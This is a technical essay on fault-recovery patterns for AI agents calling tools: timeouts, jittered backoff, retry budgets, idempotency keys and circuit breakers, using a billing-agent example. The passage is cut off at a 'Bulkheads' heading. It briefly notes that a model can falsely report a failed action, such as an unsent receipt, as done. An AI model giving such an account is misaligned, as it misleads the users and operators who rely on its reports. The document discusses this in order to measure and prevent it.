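# Timeouts, backoff, idempotency keys and circuit breakers as recovery behaviours for AI agents

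## What goes wrong when an agent calls a tool, and which behaviours limit the harm?

Programmers use timeouts, spaced retries, idempotency keys and circuit breakers to help software cope when another program it depends on fails. Web companies settled on these techniques because a large website consists of many small programs, called microservices, that send each other requests over a network. Any request can get lost, get a late reply or return an error. A language model that issues refunds or books flights now sends requests to the same services over the same networks, so it runs into the same failures.

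### The agent loop

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, defines an agent as "a model plus a harness". The model is a trained network that takes in text and produces text. The harness is the ordinary software around it, which sends the model's requests to outside programs (the tools) and returns the results.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness builds a prompt from its instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a closing message to the user or a request for a tool call. If it returns a request, the harness makes the call, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle stops when the model produces a closing message, which may be hundreds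 of tool calls later.

An agent that bills orders for a shop might read an order, charge the customer's card and email a receipt, using a separate tool call for each step. The model has no direct contact with the network. Its only information about the charge is the text that the harness appends to the prompt, which may be a single line reporting a timeout.

The harness can retry a failed call before the model receives anything, or it can pass the error to the model and let it decide what to do. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) and Barbaste and colleagues both count failure recovery among the harness's jobs. In practice, the division between harness and model is not strict. In Codex, for example, the model can set the time limit on a shell command as an argument of the call.

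### How calls fail

When the agent tries to read the order, it may get back HTTP status 503, the standard code for "service unavailable". The fault may be transient and go away by itself. For example, if a server is restarting, the same call will work in ten seconds. Or the fault may be persistent and last for the whole task, so retrying won't help. The agent should wait and retry if the fault is transient, and stop and report it if it is persistent, but the first error often looks much the same in both cases. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested agents in LIMBO, a sandbox of six simulated services where both faults show up as a 503.

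Engineers disagree about how often a retry works. *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, an article in the Amazon Builders' Library, says that a second try often succeeds because large systems seldom fail as a single unit. Michael Nygard argued in his talk *Failure Comes in Flavors* that faults cluster and last for minutes or hours, so an immediate retry is overwhelmingly likely to fail too. The disagreement may partly reflect whether the caller can reach more than one server. Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues at Netflix found in *Automating chaos experiments in production* (2019) that retrying on a different server often resolves the problem, while Nygard, judging by his slides, seems to be considering a single remote host. An agent usually has one address to call and cannot see what is behind it, which is a reason to wait before retrying whichever side is right.

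Overload needs separate treatment because every retry by the caller adds to the load. An overloaded service starts to delay requests or refuse them, often with status 429 and a note of how long to wait. According to the Amazon article, retries can keep the load high long after the original problem has gone.

A rejected request is one that the service could interpret well enough to refuse. For example, if the billing service has renamed a field, the agent's charge may come back with status 400. Resending the same request won't help; the agent has to correct it. However, an unchanged request can succeed later if the service takes time to copy new data among its own servers, as some do. A charge against a customer record created a second ago may fail with "no such customer" and succeed shortly afterwards.

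Now suppose the charge times out. The request may never have arrived, the charge may have gone through but the network lost the reply, or the request may still be in a queue and reach the card a minute and a half later, after the agent has moved on (a late commit). The agent receives the same timeout in all three cases, and an HTTP 500 error can leave the same doubt. This is an ambiguous outcome. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) points out that retrying may duplicate the action, while assuming success may hide the fact that it never happened. A customer can also be charged twice without any error, if the network delivers one request twice (redelivery) and the agent gets an ordinary success message.

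The last kind of failure is a wrong answer that looks normal. Twilio's *Billing Incident Post-Mortem* describes a case close to the running example. Twilio sells phone and text-message services to other businesses. On July 18, 2013, a network fault made all the copies of its balance database reconnect and request a full update at the same moment, which overloaded the main copy. When engineers restarted the main copy, it loaded the wrong configuration file, showed every balance as zero and could not record changes. Because zero is a valid balance, the billing program accepted it and charged the customer's card to top it up. The program could not store the payment, so it read zero again at the next text message and charged the card again. The incident affected 1.4% of customers. A limit on retries after failed charges would not have stopped it, because the charges were succeeding. Twilio's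 fix was to block charges whenever balances are missing or unwritable, and to check them against a second set of records.

### The recovery behaviours

Each behaviour below answers some of these failures and leaves others alone.

| Behaviour | What it is | What it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | The longest time a caller waits for an answer before it gives up on the call | A tool that hangs |
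| Bounded retry | Repeating a failed call up to a fixed number of times | Transient faults |
| Exponential backoff | Multiplying the wait before each further retry, usually by two, up to a cap | Longer transient faults; overload |
| Jitter | Randomness added to waits, so that many callers do not retry at the same moment | Overload |
| Retry budget | A limit on retries as a share of all calls | Overload; persistent faults |
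| Idempotency key | A label for one intended action, so that the service carries it out once however often the request arrives | Ambiguous outcomes; redelivery |
| Read-back | Querying the service to see whether an earlier action took effect | Ambiguous outcomes, unless the action is still in flight |
| Circuit breaker | A switch that blocks calls to a service after too many failures and lets test calls through later | Persistent faults; overload |
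| Bulkhead | A separate allotment of resources for each service that the caller depends on | One slow tool using up everything |
| Graceful degradation | A reduced but correctly labelled result when a part is unavailable | Persistent faults |
| Request repair | Correcting the arguments in line with the error message | Rejected requests |
| Cross-checking | Comparing an answer with a second source before acting on it | Wrong answers that look normal |

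Some of these behaviours create problems that others must handle. A timeout frees a caller that would otherwise hang, but if the call was a charge, the agent can't tell whether it went through. A retry can overcome a transient fault, but it worsens an overload and may charge the customer twice. The right combination therefore depends on the call. Our agent can repeat the order lookup with little risk because reading changes nothing. It should repeat the charge only with the same idempotency key or after a read-back shows that the first attempt failed. The receipt is harder to retry safely. In LIMBO, as with much real email, the mail tool accepts no key, nobody can unsend a message, and a search of the sent folder runs two minutes behind. If the mail service is down for good, the best the agent can do is report that the charge went through but the receipt was not sent.

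### From a book to fault injection

Nygard did much to spread these ideas. His book *Release It!* came out in March 2007, and O'Reilly's page for it lists a chapter on "stability patterns". In his talk, he names timeouts, circuit breakers and bulkheads among these patterns. *Circuit Breaker* (2014), an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, credits the book with making the circuit breaker popular. Nygard added material on microservices in *Release It!, 2nd Edition* (2018).

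Netflix turned the patterns into a library, Hystrix, that any of its programmers could use. InfoQ's *Netflix Hystrix* (2012) traces the library to work that began in 2011. By its release, Hystrix handled tens of billions of calls a day in separate threads. A programmer wraps a risky call in a Hystrix command, which applies a timeout, draws on a small pool of threads reserved for that service (the bulkhead), refuses calls when none are free, and can stop all calls to the service. The programmer can also supply a fallback. If Netflix's personalised recommendations fail, viewers see a row of generally popular titles. Netflix no longer develops Hystrix and uses a successor library, resilience4j, for new projects, but it still endorses the concepts.

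Recovery code rarely runs, and Basiri and colleagues give this as a main reason for fault injection, which means causing failures on purpose to see how a system responds. Nygard had already proposed testing against a fake server that misbehaved differently on each port; one port replied at one byte per second. Meiklejohn (2024), in *Resilient Microservice Applications, by Design, and without the Chaos*, traces the practice from there through the "game days" at Amazon, Google and Stripe, where staff staged an outage and watched the response. During one of these, Google discovered that its monitoring and alerting ran only in the data centre where it was simulating a power cut. Netflix's Chaos Monkey shut down live servers at random. A later Netflix platform made one chosen service fail for a small share of users, such as 1%, and compared how many of them could still start a video with how many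 could in a control group of the same size.

### Gremlin's four checks

*Gremlin* (Heorhiadi, Rajagopalan and colleagues, 2016) describes a framework designed to test microservices more precisely than random breakage does. (The framework is unrelated to the later company of the same name.) Because microservices interact only over the network, a tester can stage a failure by tampering with their messages and use the same messages to see how the caller reacts.

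Gremlin places a small relay program beside each service, and the service's outgoing calls pass through it. The relay can abort a message and return an error, delay the message, or modify its contents. A tester writes a short Python "recipe" that specifies an outage and the expected reaction. To imitate an overloaded service, one recipe aborts a quarter of the requests with a 503 and delays the rest by 100 milliseconds, while the real service keeps running normally. Another recipe alters a value inside a successful reply, which produces the wrong answer that looks normal. The relays log all traffic, and Gremlin then searches the log for evidence of four patterns. The right-hand column below applies each check to the billing agent, with illustrative numbers.

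| Check | What must hold for a microservice | The same statement for the billing agent |
|---|---|---|
| HasTimeouts | It answers its own callers within a set time | It replies to the user within five minutes even if the card service hangs |
| HasBoundedRetries | After a run of errors, it sends at most a set number of further requests in the next minute | After five 503s from the order service, it makes at most three more reads in the next minute |
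| HasCircuitBreaker | After a threshold of failures it sends nothing for a set period, and a set number of successes restores normal service | After five failed emails it makes no mail call for ten minutes, then tries one |
| HasBulkHead | While one dependency is slow, it keeps up a minimum rate of requests to the others | While the mail service hangs, it goes on billing other orders |

IBM developers found real faults when they used Gremlin on a company application made of four microservices, without changing its code. One team spotted bugs just by writing down what its service should do. Another found that Unirest, a library with over 38,000 downloads that was meant to handle timeouts, passed some connection timeouts to the rest of the program as errors. Heorhiadi and colleagues also tested ElasticPress, a plugin that improves search on WordPress sites by using a separate search service.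 When that service returned an error or could not be reached, the plugin correctly fell back to the ordinary search. But it had no timeout, so every delay the testers added increased the page's response time by the full amount. It also had no circuit breaker, so after 100 failed requests in a row, it still sent the next 100 and waited three seconds for each.

The list is useful for agents because every entry describes behaviour that can be checked against a log, without inspecting a program's source code or guessing at a model's reasoning. A harness already records each tool call, and with timestamps added, most of the right-hand column can be checked by counting.

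The four checks are incomplete as a set of targets. HasBoundedRetries only limits the number of retries, so an agent that gives up at the first error passes. All four checks examine messages rather than effects, so an agent that charges twice for one order can also pass. This gap is notable because Heorhiadi and colleagues cite Twilio's repeated billing among the outages that motivate their work. Meiklejohn also objects that Gremlin tests whether a mechanism is present but not what the application does once the mechanism has failed. This objection is stronger for agents, because a program whose retries run out usually returns an error, whereas a model can write a fluent message saying that the receipt is on its way. Li's sandbox closes part of the gap with an effect ledger, which records every action that took effect and is hidden from the agent.

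### Training by reward

A test of this kind can also supply a training signal. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a program gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. An outcome reward depends only on how the task ended. For example, an attempt might earn one point if the card shows the payment and the receipt is in the customer's inbox. A behaviour reward scores a particular kind of step, such as waiting before a retry or reusing the same idempotency key.

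An outcome reward lets the model find its own method, but it can only teach what the final check measures. Li notes that earlier studies of recovery scored agents by task success, so a duplicate action didn't lower their scores. LIMBO therefore measures both task success, which depends on the state at the end of the episode, and exactly-once success, which also requires that no action took effect more often than it should have at any point. An agent that charges a customer twice and then refunds one payment can achieve task success but not exactly-once success. A behaviour reward could penalise the second charge as it happens, but it could also reward an agent for waiting before it resends a request that the service will never accept.

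## How long should a caller wait, and how often should it try again?

Before the billing agent's harness sends its first request, a programmer has to decide how long it should wait for an answer. The other choices, such as how long to pause before retrying and how many times to retry, apply once a call has failed.

### Choosing a timeout

Amazon's engineers set a timeout by first choosing an acceptable rate of false timeouts, which are calls the caller abandons although a good answer was on its way. Then they look up the matching percentile in the service's response times. For a rate of 0.1%, that is the 99.9th percentile (p99.9), the time within which 999 out of 1,000 replies arrive. If that time is 400 milliseconds for the order service, they set the timeout at 400 milliseconds and accept that the caller will abandon about one healthy lookup in every 1,000.

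A timeout that is too long ties up the caller's memory and connections while it waits for a reply that may never come. A timeout that is too short is more dangerous, because every false timeout leads to a retry, which adds traffic. The Amazon Builders' Library article warns that a small rise in response times can lead to a complete outage as callers start to retry every request.

The method needs adjusting in some cases. If the order service typically replies in 380 milliseconds and almost always within 400, a slowdown of 30 milliseconds pushes more than half of all calls over the 400-millisecond limit, so Amazon adds some padding for services like this. It also adds a reasonable worst case for network delay when callers reach the service over the internet. The timer also may not measure what the programmer thinks it does. One system with a limit of about 20 milliseconds had timeouts after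 each new release because the timer included opening a secure connection, which took longer than that. The first requests from each new server failed until the team started opening the connections before the server received traffic.

Percentiles work less well for some of an agent's tools. A shell command may list a folder in a few milliseconds or run a test suite for half an hour, and no single percentile describes both. For such tools, it probably makes sense to let the model set the limit for each command, as Codex does. The acceptable rate of false timeouts also depends on the call. A charge deserves a longer limit than a lookup, because an agent that abandons a lookup can repeat it, while one that abandons a charge doesn't know whether the customer has paid.

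Deadlines are easy to get partly wrong. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, Joshi (2026) listed 30 decisions that a harness must make, each with a testable rule, and checked his own desktop harness, Crewroom, against the list. Crewroom failed the items on deadlines and on limiting retries, although it had passed earlier tests of the main rule for each.

### Which errors deserve another try

HTTP, the protocol most of these services use, has a simple rule. Status codes in the 400s mean the caller made a mistake, so the same request will fail again, while codes in the 500s mean the server had a problem, so the same request may succeed later.

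Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses a more detailed rule in its SDKs, the libraries through which other programs call its services. According to AWS's *Retry behavior*, an SDK checks the error code first and uses the HTTP status only if it doesn't recognise the code. It retries a status 400 with the code "RequestTimeout", but returns a 400 with "ValidationException" to the program without retrying. If a service sends a status in the 500s with a code that means "slow down", the SDK treats it as throttling and waits longer before retrying.

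Rules like this are less reliable for services that are slow to copy new data among their own servers, which engineers call eventual consistency. The AWS SDKs don't retry when a record is missing, but an agent that has just created the customer record has good reason to wait and try once more. The model can take that earlier step into account because it is in the prompt, whereas a library that looks only at the error code cannot.

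In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) studied public bug reports from 1,774 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to models. Of the failures they could classify, 91.3% were permanent, 8.0% were intermittent and only 0.75% were transient. The reports probably undercount transient faults, because people seldom report an error that vanished on the second try. Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge this bias and use the figures as a stress test. Still, the figures suggest that lasting faults are common enough in these tools for a caller to need a firm limit on retries.

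### Spacing the retries

Exponential backoff sets the wait before each retry with a short formula:

wait = min(cap, base × 2ⁿ)

Here *n* is 0 for the first retry and increases by 1 with each retry. With a base of one second, the first four waits are 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds. Without the cap, the eleventh wait would be about 17 minutes.

When many callers use the formula and fail together, they also retry together. *Exponential Backoff and Jitter in Java*, an article by the database library maker Redisson, gives the example of 500 copies of a program that time out at about the same moment. They all retry after one second, again at three seconds and again at seven. The waves come further apart, but each still contains 500 requests. Jitter spreads the requests out by making the waits random. The table gives the three common variants, where *exp* is the result of the formula above. The totals are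 for four retries with a base of one second and no cap.

| Variant | Wait before each retry | Range of total wait | Mean total wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| No jitter | exp | 15 s | 15 s |
| Full jitter | A random time between 0 and exp | 0 to 15 s | 7.5 s |
| Equal jitter | Half of exp, plus a random time between 0 and half of exp | 7.5 to 15 s | 11.25 s |
| Decorrelated jitter | A random time between the base and three times the previous wait | 4 to 120 s | About 20 s |

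Under full jitter, the four waits have ceilings of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds. Each wait averages half its ceiling, which gives 0.5 + 1 + 2 + 4 = 7.5 seconds. Decorrelated jitter takes much longer because each wait builds on the last one. (The first wait counts the base as its predecessor.)

In a 2015 post, *Exponential Backoff And Jitter*, AWS engineer Marc Brooker used a simulation to argue for jitter. Bellani's *A simple way to deal with the principal threat to scalability* quotes his description of the simulation, in which many clients start at the same time and try to update the same database row, and one succeeds in each round. Backoff without jitter was "the clear loser", as quoted by Redisson, taking more requests and more time than any jittered version. Equal jitter needed slightly more requests than full jitter and took much longer. Brooker's *Jitter*, published two weeks later, concluded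 that backoff is good but isn't enough to prevent wasted time and effort. A 2023 update by AWS to the original post notes that most of its SDKs now support both backoff and jitter.

Full jitter makes a lone caller more likely to give up too early. Suppose the order service needs ten seconds to restart. Ignoring the time the calls take, plain doubling makes its fourth retry after 15 seconds and succeeds. Under full jitter, the four waits add up to more than ten seconds only about one time in five, so the agent will usually give up before the service is back. A fifth retry would raise the mean total wait to 15.5 seconds. Redisson notes that a single client gets most of the benefit from plain doubling, because there are no other clients to collide with. Its library uses equal jitter by default, which guarantees a minimum wait.

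The AWS defaults stop retrying much sooner. AWS made a new set standard on November 10, 2026, although availability still varies by SDK. An SDK now makes three attempts in total and uses full jitter with a cap of 20 seconds. The base is 50 milliseconds for transient errors and one second for throttling. According to AWS, the base previously ranged from 10 milliseconds to one second depending on the SDK. The two waits after a transient error now average 25 and 50 milliseconds. That is long enough for a dropped connection, but if a service takes ten seconds to restart, all three attempts will be over before it is back. Someone who has asked an agent to bill an order can usually wait far longer than someone loading a web page, so a harness that copies these defaults will report some failures that longer waits would have avoided.

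### Limiting retries across many calls

If every call is failing, a caller that retries each one three times sends four times its normal traffic to a service that is already failing, and even more if several layers of software retry independently. Google's engineers therefore use a second limit, which Redisson describes. Each client tracks what share of its requests are retries and stops retrying when that share exceeds 10%. With three attempts per request (the first call and two retries), traffic can grow to almost three times its normal level without the second limit, but generally grows to about 1.1 times with it.

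A token bucket does much the same thing without calculating a percentage. Suppose each successful call adds 0.1 token to the bucket and each retry removes one. When the bucket is empty, the caller still makes new calls but doesn't retry the ones that fail. In normal operation the bucket stays full and doesn't limit retries.

Suppose a caller makes 1,000 calls to a service where each attempt has an independent 50% chance of failing. If it allows up to three retries per call, it makes 500 first retries, 250 second retries and 125 third retries, or 875 in all, and about 938 calls eventually succeed. With the token bucket, once the initial tokens are gone, retries can't exceed a tenth of the successes. Half of all attempts succeed, so the maximum number of retries *R* is given by *R* = 0.1 × 0.5 × (1,000 + *R*), which is about 53. About 526 calls then succeed, only 26 more than with no retries.

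The bucket has removed almost all of the extra load, along with almost all of the benefit of retrying. Whether that is worthwhile depends on why the calls are failing. If the failures are independent, the bucket has prevented about 400 successes. If the service is overloaded, another 875 requests would have made things worse. A client can rarely tell which is true from the errors it gets, and using the bucket means assuming overload.

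The AWS SDKs have used a token bucket to limit retries since 2016. The current bucket holds 500 tokens, and a retry takes 14 after a transient error or 5 after throttling. A successful retry returns the tokens it took, and a call that succeeds the first time adds one. Retries after transient errors used to take 5 tokens, but AWS raised the number so that retries would stop sooner in a long outage. According to AWS, the bucket begins to drain when transient errors affect roughly 22% of requests. That figure matches a service where each attempt fails independently. If the same requests fail every time, each one uses two retries and takes 28 tokens, so the bucket begins to drain once more than about one request in 29 fails.

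Brooker's *Fixing retries with token buckets and circuit breakers* (2022) compared four policies in a simulation. A hundred independent clients called one service, which failed at random at a rate that Brooker varied. The policies were no retries, up to three retries, a token bucket, and a circuit breaker that blocked retries but let every first attempt through.

| Policy | Success for the client | Extra load on the service |
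|---|---|---|
| No retries | Falls in line with the failure rate | None |
| Up to three retries | Highest | Highest; four times the normal traffic if every call fails |
| Token bucket | Close to three retries while failures are rare | Small but continuing when failures are common |
| Circuit breaker for retries | Good while failures are rare, then the same as no retries | None once the breaker has tripped |

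Brooker thought both the bucket and the breaker did what most applications need, succeeding when failures are rare and adding little load when they are common. However, the breaker may switch back and forth between retrying and not retrying. His simulated service failed at random and couldn't become overloaded, so he measured the extra load each policy creates but not the harm that load would do.

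He then divided the same total number of requests among 10, 100 or 1,000 clients. Each client has only its own calls as evidence of how the service is doing, and with 1,000 clients each makes very few. The breakers tripped too early, so the clients using them behaved more as if they never retried. The clients using buckets each started with a full one and made too few calls to empty it, so they retried almost as freely as if they had no budget.

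This second result matters for agents because an agent working on one task is a very small client. Under the AWS rules, about 18 of its calls would have to fail completely before the bucket stopped its retries, and many tasks don't include 18 calls to the same service. If a thousand agents each had a fresh bucket, the buckets would hardly limit their combined retries. The agents would need to share one bucket, which Brooker expects to add a lot of complexity because the clients have to find and communicate with each other. Sharing a bucket may be easier for a company that runs its agents' harnesses on its own servers than for one whose users run them on their laptops.

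### When backoff only postpones the load

A retry budget reduces the number of requests, whereas backoff may only delay them. Brooker argues in *What is Backoff For?* (2022) that delaying them is enough when an overload is short. If a sale starts at noon and the service is overloaded for a few seconds, spreading the retries over the next half minute lets it catch up.

In a long overload, the effect of backing off depends on who is calling. Brooker's first case is a website with a million customers who each visit about once a day. Customers who back off all still retry later, and new customers keep arriving who don't know that anyone else has backed off. The delayed retries can also slow recovery, because they form a hidden queue of work that the service has to clear.

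Brooker's other case is a small group of workers that each finish one job before starting the next, so a wait delays all the work behind it. A worker that normally makes one call per second slows to one every nine seconds if its calls keep failing and it waits eight seconds after each failure. In Brooker's simulations, backoff had almost no effect on the extra traffic when the number of clients was unlimited, but it worked well with a limited number of clients that made one request at a time. The effect depends on how many requests can run in parallel, so a single program that starts a new thread for every request behaves like an unlimited number of clients.

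A single agent is usually a serial client. It makes a call and reads the result before deciding on the next one, so a harness that pauses for eight seconds reduces the agent's load on the service. The same is true of twenty agents working through a fixed queue of orders. Pausing helps much less when a product has a million users, each of whom can start a new agent at any time. Each new agent makes its first call however long the others are waiting, so backoff can't bring the load down, and the operator has to limit retries or the number of agents running at once. An agent also stops being serial if its harness runs several tool calls in parallel or lets it start helper agents.

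Scheduled agents can cause a sharp spike in requests even when nothing has failed. If a thousand shops tell their agents to bill at nine o'clock, the card service gets a thousand first attempts at once. Amazon therefore adds jitter to scheduled jobs. Each machine keeps the same offset from run to run, so any overload follows a pattern that engineers can trace.

### Making an agent wait

An ordinary program waits by calling a sleep function, but a model has no built-in equivalent. If it writes that it will try again in 30 seconds and then outputs a tool call, the harness will normally run that call at once. An agent can wait only if the harness delays the call or the model has a tool that takes time to return.

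Many harnesses already delay some calls. The one in *Finance Agent Benchmark* (2025) retries rate-limited calls (status 429) up to eight times, with jittered exponential backoff. *PAST-Bench* (2026) lists how several personal agents retry failed calls to the model. For example, nanobot waits 1, 2 and 4 seconds, while Agent-Zero retries up to twice with a delay of 1.5 seconds. Practice differs more for failed tool calls. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) reports that a plugin for Google's agent framework retries a failed tool up to three times with guidance for the model, whereas OpenAI's framework turns the error into a message and leaves the next step to the model.

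The alternative is to give the model a way to wait. A coding agent can run a sleep command in its terminal. *SentinelBench* (2026), which tests agents on long monitoring jobs, provides a tool called wait_for, which takes a condition in plain language and a maximum time in seconds. The tool watches a web page, periodically uses a language model to check whether the condition holds, and checks once more when the time runs out. The agent makes a single call, which returns when there is something to act on.

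Without such help, an instruction to wait can stop an agent. In *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, Xu and Wu (2026) examined error messages in 150 popular MCP servers. Thirty of the rate-limit messages told the caller what to do next. Twenty of those said to wait and retry, and none named the call to repeat. Xu and Wu also tested five OpenAI models on 24 tasks in which one call hit a rate limit. The agents had no clock or terminal and could only call the task's tools.

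| Error message | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| "Operation failed." | 59% |
| The cause alone (a rate limit) | 5% |
| The cause, then "Wait before retrying." | 6% |
| The cause, then an instruction to wait a few seconds and call the named tool again | 88% |

The agents did far better when the message gave no cause. When it mentioned the rate limit, most of them ended their turn without calling again. Xu and Wu point out that stopping is consistent with how HTTP clients are meant to interpret a 429, and an agent that can't wait has few other ways to comply. The jump to 88% should also be read cautiously, because the test enforced no delay and agents could "recover" by calling again without waiting. Against a real rate limit, many of those calls would probably have met another 429. Naming the call gets the agent to try again, but something else has to supply the delay, and the test doesn't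 show whether an agent with a clock would wait as long as the message specifies.

A harness can read the waiting time from the error and hold the call until that time has passed. The AWS SDKs do this for services that state a time, but they wait at least as long as their own backoff would require and at most five seconds longer. An agent's harness might reasonably accept a longer delay.

Automatic waiting doesn't always improve results. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes a test on 102 coding tasks in which the harness retried failed actions at most twice, after one and two seconds, and then let the agent decide what to do next. Task success didn't change significantly under any condition. When the fault was transient, agents without automatic retries recovered in all 102 runs, so retries couldn't improve recovery. In another 101 runs, under a condition called "late loss", no operation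 in the environment succeeded after the first automatic retry, so the extra attempts only used up steps from the agent's limit.

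## When should a caller stop using a failing tool, and what should it do instead?

A retry limit applies to each call separately. If the order service is down, the billing agent can give up on one order after three attempts, move to the next order and make three more. A retry budget prevents most retries but still allows every first attempt. A circuit breaker can stop first attempts too, because it counts failures across calls.

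### The three states

A circuit breaker sits between the caller and the service. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern* gives it three states. In the closed state, calls go through and the breaker counts recent failures. (The name follows electrical wiring, where current flows through a closed circuit.) When the count passes a threshold, the breaker switches to the open state and returns an error immediately for every call, without contacting the service. After a cool-down it becomes half-open and lets a few test calls through. If they succeed, it closes and resets its count, but if one fails, it opens again and the cool-down restarts. Limiting the test calls protects a service that has just restarted and can't yet handle its full load.

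| Setting | What it controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Failure window | How far back the breaker counts | 60 seconds |
| Threshold | How many failures open it | Half of all calls in the window, or five timeouts in a row |
| Cool-down | How long it stays open before a test | 30 seconds |
| Test calls | How many successes close it again | One, or several in succession |

The first three examples come from AWS's *AGENTOPS04-BP03 Develop fallback behavior and error handling for tool invocations*, which recommends a circuit breaker for every outside service an agent depends on. Microsoft lists a shorter default cool-down of five seconds for its .NET circuit breaker.

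Some errors, such as rejected requests, shouldn't count towards the threshold because they are poor evidence that the service is down. *Circuit Breaker* suggests separate thresholds for different errors, such as ten for timeouts but three for failed connections. If an overloaded service returns a retry delay of a few minutes, the breaker can open at once and stay open for that long.

### One agent in a ten-minute outage

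Suppose the order service hangs for ten minutes while the billing agent is trying to read an order. The model takes five seconds to produce each tool call, and the harness abandons a call after 20 seconds. The harness doesn't retry calls, but the user has told the agent to keep trying.

Without a breaker, each attempt takes 25 seconds. The agent makes 24 failed calls, and the 25th succeeds five seconds after the service comes back.

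With AWS's example settings, the breaker opens after five timeouts, or 125 seconds. It then refuses calls instantly, so the model can retry every five seconds. The model gets five refusals before the cool-down ends and its next call goes through as a test. The test hangs for 20 seconds, the breaker opens again, and the cycle repeats. The table covers everything up to and including the successful call.

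| Set-up | Calls that reach the service | Model turns | Time until the agent has the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| No breaker | 25 | 25 | 605 s |
| Breaker that refuses calls | 15 | 65 | 605 s |
| Breaker, with the harness holding the call until a test succeeds | 15 | 6 | 605 s |
| The same, with a cool-down that doubles after each failed test | 9 | 6 | 635 s |

The agent in the second row takes 65 turns because it uses a model turn each time the breaker refuses its call, and refusals come back faster than timeouts. An ordinary program loses almost nothing on a refusal. Many models would give up well before the 65th turn, but the order would still not be read. If the harness holds the call and tests whether the tool has recovered, the model uses no turns while the breaker is open.

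Microsoft suggests lengthening the cool-down if the fault persists. Here, doubling it prevents six more calls to the service but delays the agent by 30 seconds. If the service had recovered just after the third failed test, the agent would have waited almost four minutes for a tool that was already working. A long timeout on test calls adds to the delay. Napkin Math describes Semian, a breaker library that allows a shorter timeout for test calls than for normal calls.

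Holding the call works when the agent has nothing else to do. If the agent has other work that doesn't need the order service, the harness should return the refusal immediately, include the time of the next test, and remove the tool from the model's list until then.

### When only part of a service has failed

A service can also fail only in part, and Brooker argues in *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?* that breakers turn partial failures into complete ones. His example is a database that divides its records by first letter among three groups of servers, called shards, covering A to H, I to R, and S to Z. When everybody tries to sign up for a convention called AaronCon, the first shard becomes overloaded and its calls start to fail, while the other two work normally. If the breaker opens, Jane and Tracy, whose records are on the working shards, lose service too. If it stays closed,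 it has no effect. To do better, the caller would have to predict whether a call with particular parameters will succeed, and callers rarely know enough about a service's internals to do that.

A circuit breaker also makes a system behave differently when the breaker is open than when it is closed, which, according to the Amazon Builders' Library article, is difficult to test and can add significantly to recovery time. *Method Overloading the Circuit* (Meiklejohn, Stark and colleagues, 2022) describes a case at the food-delivery company DoorDash that few testers would have thought to simulate. One service called four others in parallel. The first returned errors immediately, so the program cancelled the remaining calls. The breaker for the fourth service counted the cancellations as failures and opened, although that service had received no requests. A harness that runs tool calls in parallel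 and cancels the rest when one fails could have the same problem.

One reply to Brooker is to let the breaker block only retries, a policy he compared with token buckets in simulation. Jane's and Tracy's first attempts are still sent, but the overloaded shard doesn't receive their retries. This is slightly harder with agents because when a model repeats a failed call, it looks like a new request to the harness. To recognise a retry, the harness has to compare the tool and arguments with those of earlier calls.

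### Tool, operation or arguments

The other reply is to use more, smaller breakers. Meiklejohn and colleagues wrote their paper with engineers at DoorDash, where a bug that affected only one type of order once broke cancellation for every order. In a simplified version of the case, one helper function makes all the calls that create, change and cancel payments. If a programmer puts a single breaker on that function, failed cancellations will also block new payments.

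Sometimes even a breaker for each operation is too coarse. Audible had an outage after the descriptive data for an audiobook went missing. Both the app and its users retried, and because the book was popular, the requests used up the system's capacity. A breaker for that one book could have stopped them, but a breaker on all audiobook requests would itself have caused an outage.

Meiklejohn and colleagues propose breakers that keep separate counts for different arguments, but someone has to choose which arguments matter. For the cancellation bug, the type of order matters and the customer's ID probably doesn't. Splitting the counts also leaves each breaker with less evidence. If the billing agent looks up each order once or twice, a breaker for each order number will never reach five timeouts in a row.

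For most agents, the best default is probably one circuit breaker per operation. Often this means one per tool, since a tool like "send email" does one thing. But a shell or a general web-request tool can reach hundreds of unrelated services, and a breaker on the whole tool would cut off all of them when one website fails, so the harness should count failures by command or by web host. When several tools run on one server, the server should also have a breaker that counts only failed connections, so that the agent doesn't have to discover the same outage once per tool. Breakers for particular arguments are worth adding where the operator knows how a service divides its work, for instance by bank or by region.

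### One breaker for many agents

Separate breakers worked poorly for small clients in Brooker's simulation, and an agent on a single task is that kind of client. Suppose a thousand agents meet the ten-minute outage at the same moment. If each agent has its own breaker and a harness that holds calls, together they send 14,000 failed calls. If they share one breaker, they send a thousand calls before the first timeout comes back, then only 11 test calls that fail.

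AWS's *Circuit breaker pattern* keeps the breaker's state in a database table, which administrators can edit to force it open or closed. Slack's *Slowing Down to Speed Up* describes a shared breaker in Checkpoint, the company's internal system for testing and releasing its software. Checkpoint reads the error rates that other services already publish and postpones or drops jobs when a rate is too high, rather than waiting for its own jobs to fail. It has no half-open state because the published figures show when a service has recovered. If Checkpoint can't get the figures, it lets requests through, so a fault in the monitoring doesn't stop all work.

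Slack reports that cascading failures were common in its internal tools before it introduced circuit breakers, and that none occurred in the two years after. Slack also changed its test pipeline during this period, so the breakers may not fully explain the improvement.

When callers share a circuit breaker, one bad caller can block everyone. At DoorDash, a web crawler sent malformed requests, which an internal service correctly rejected with status 400. The next service turned the rejection into a 500, and a breaker further up counted the 500s until it opened and cut off other users. Models write their own tool arguments and sometimes get them wrong, so one agent could cut off many others in the same way if the tool reports every problem as a generic error. Errors that concern one user's account, such as an exceeded personal quota, should open a breaker for that user only.

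### Bulkheads

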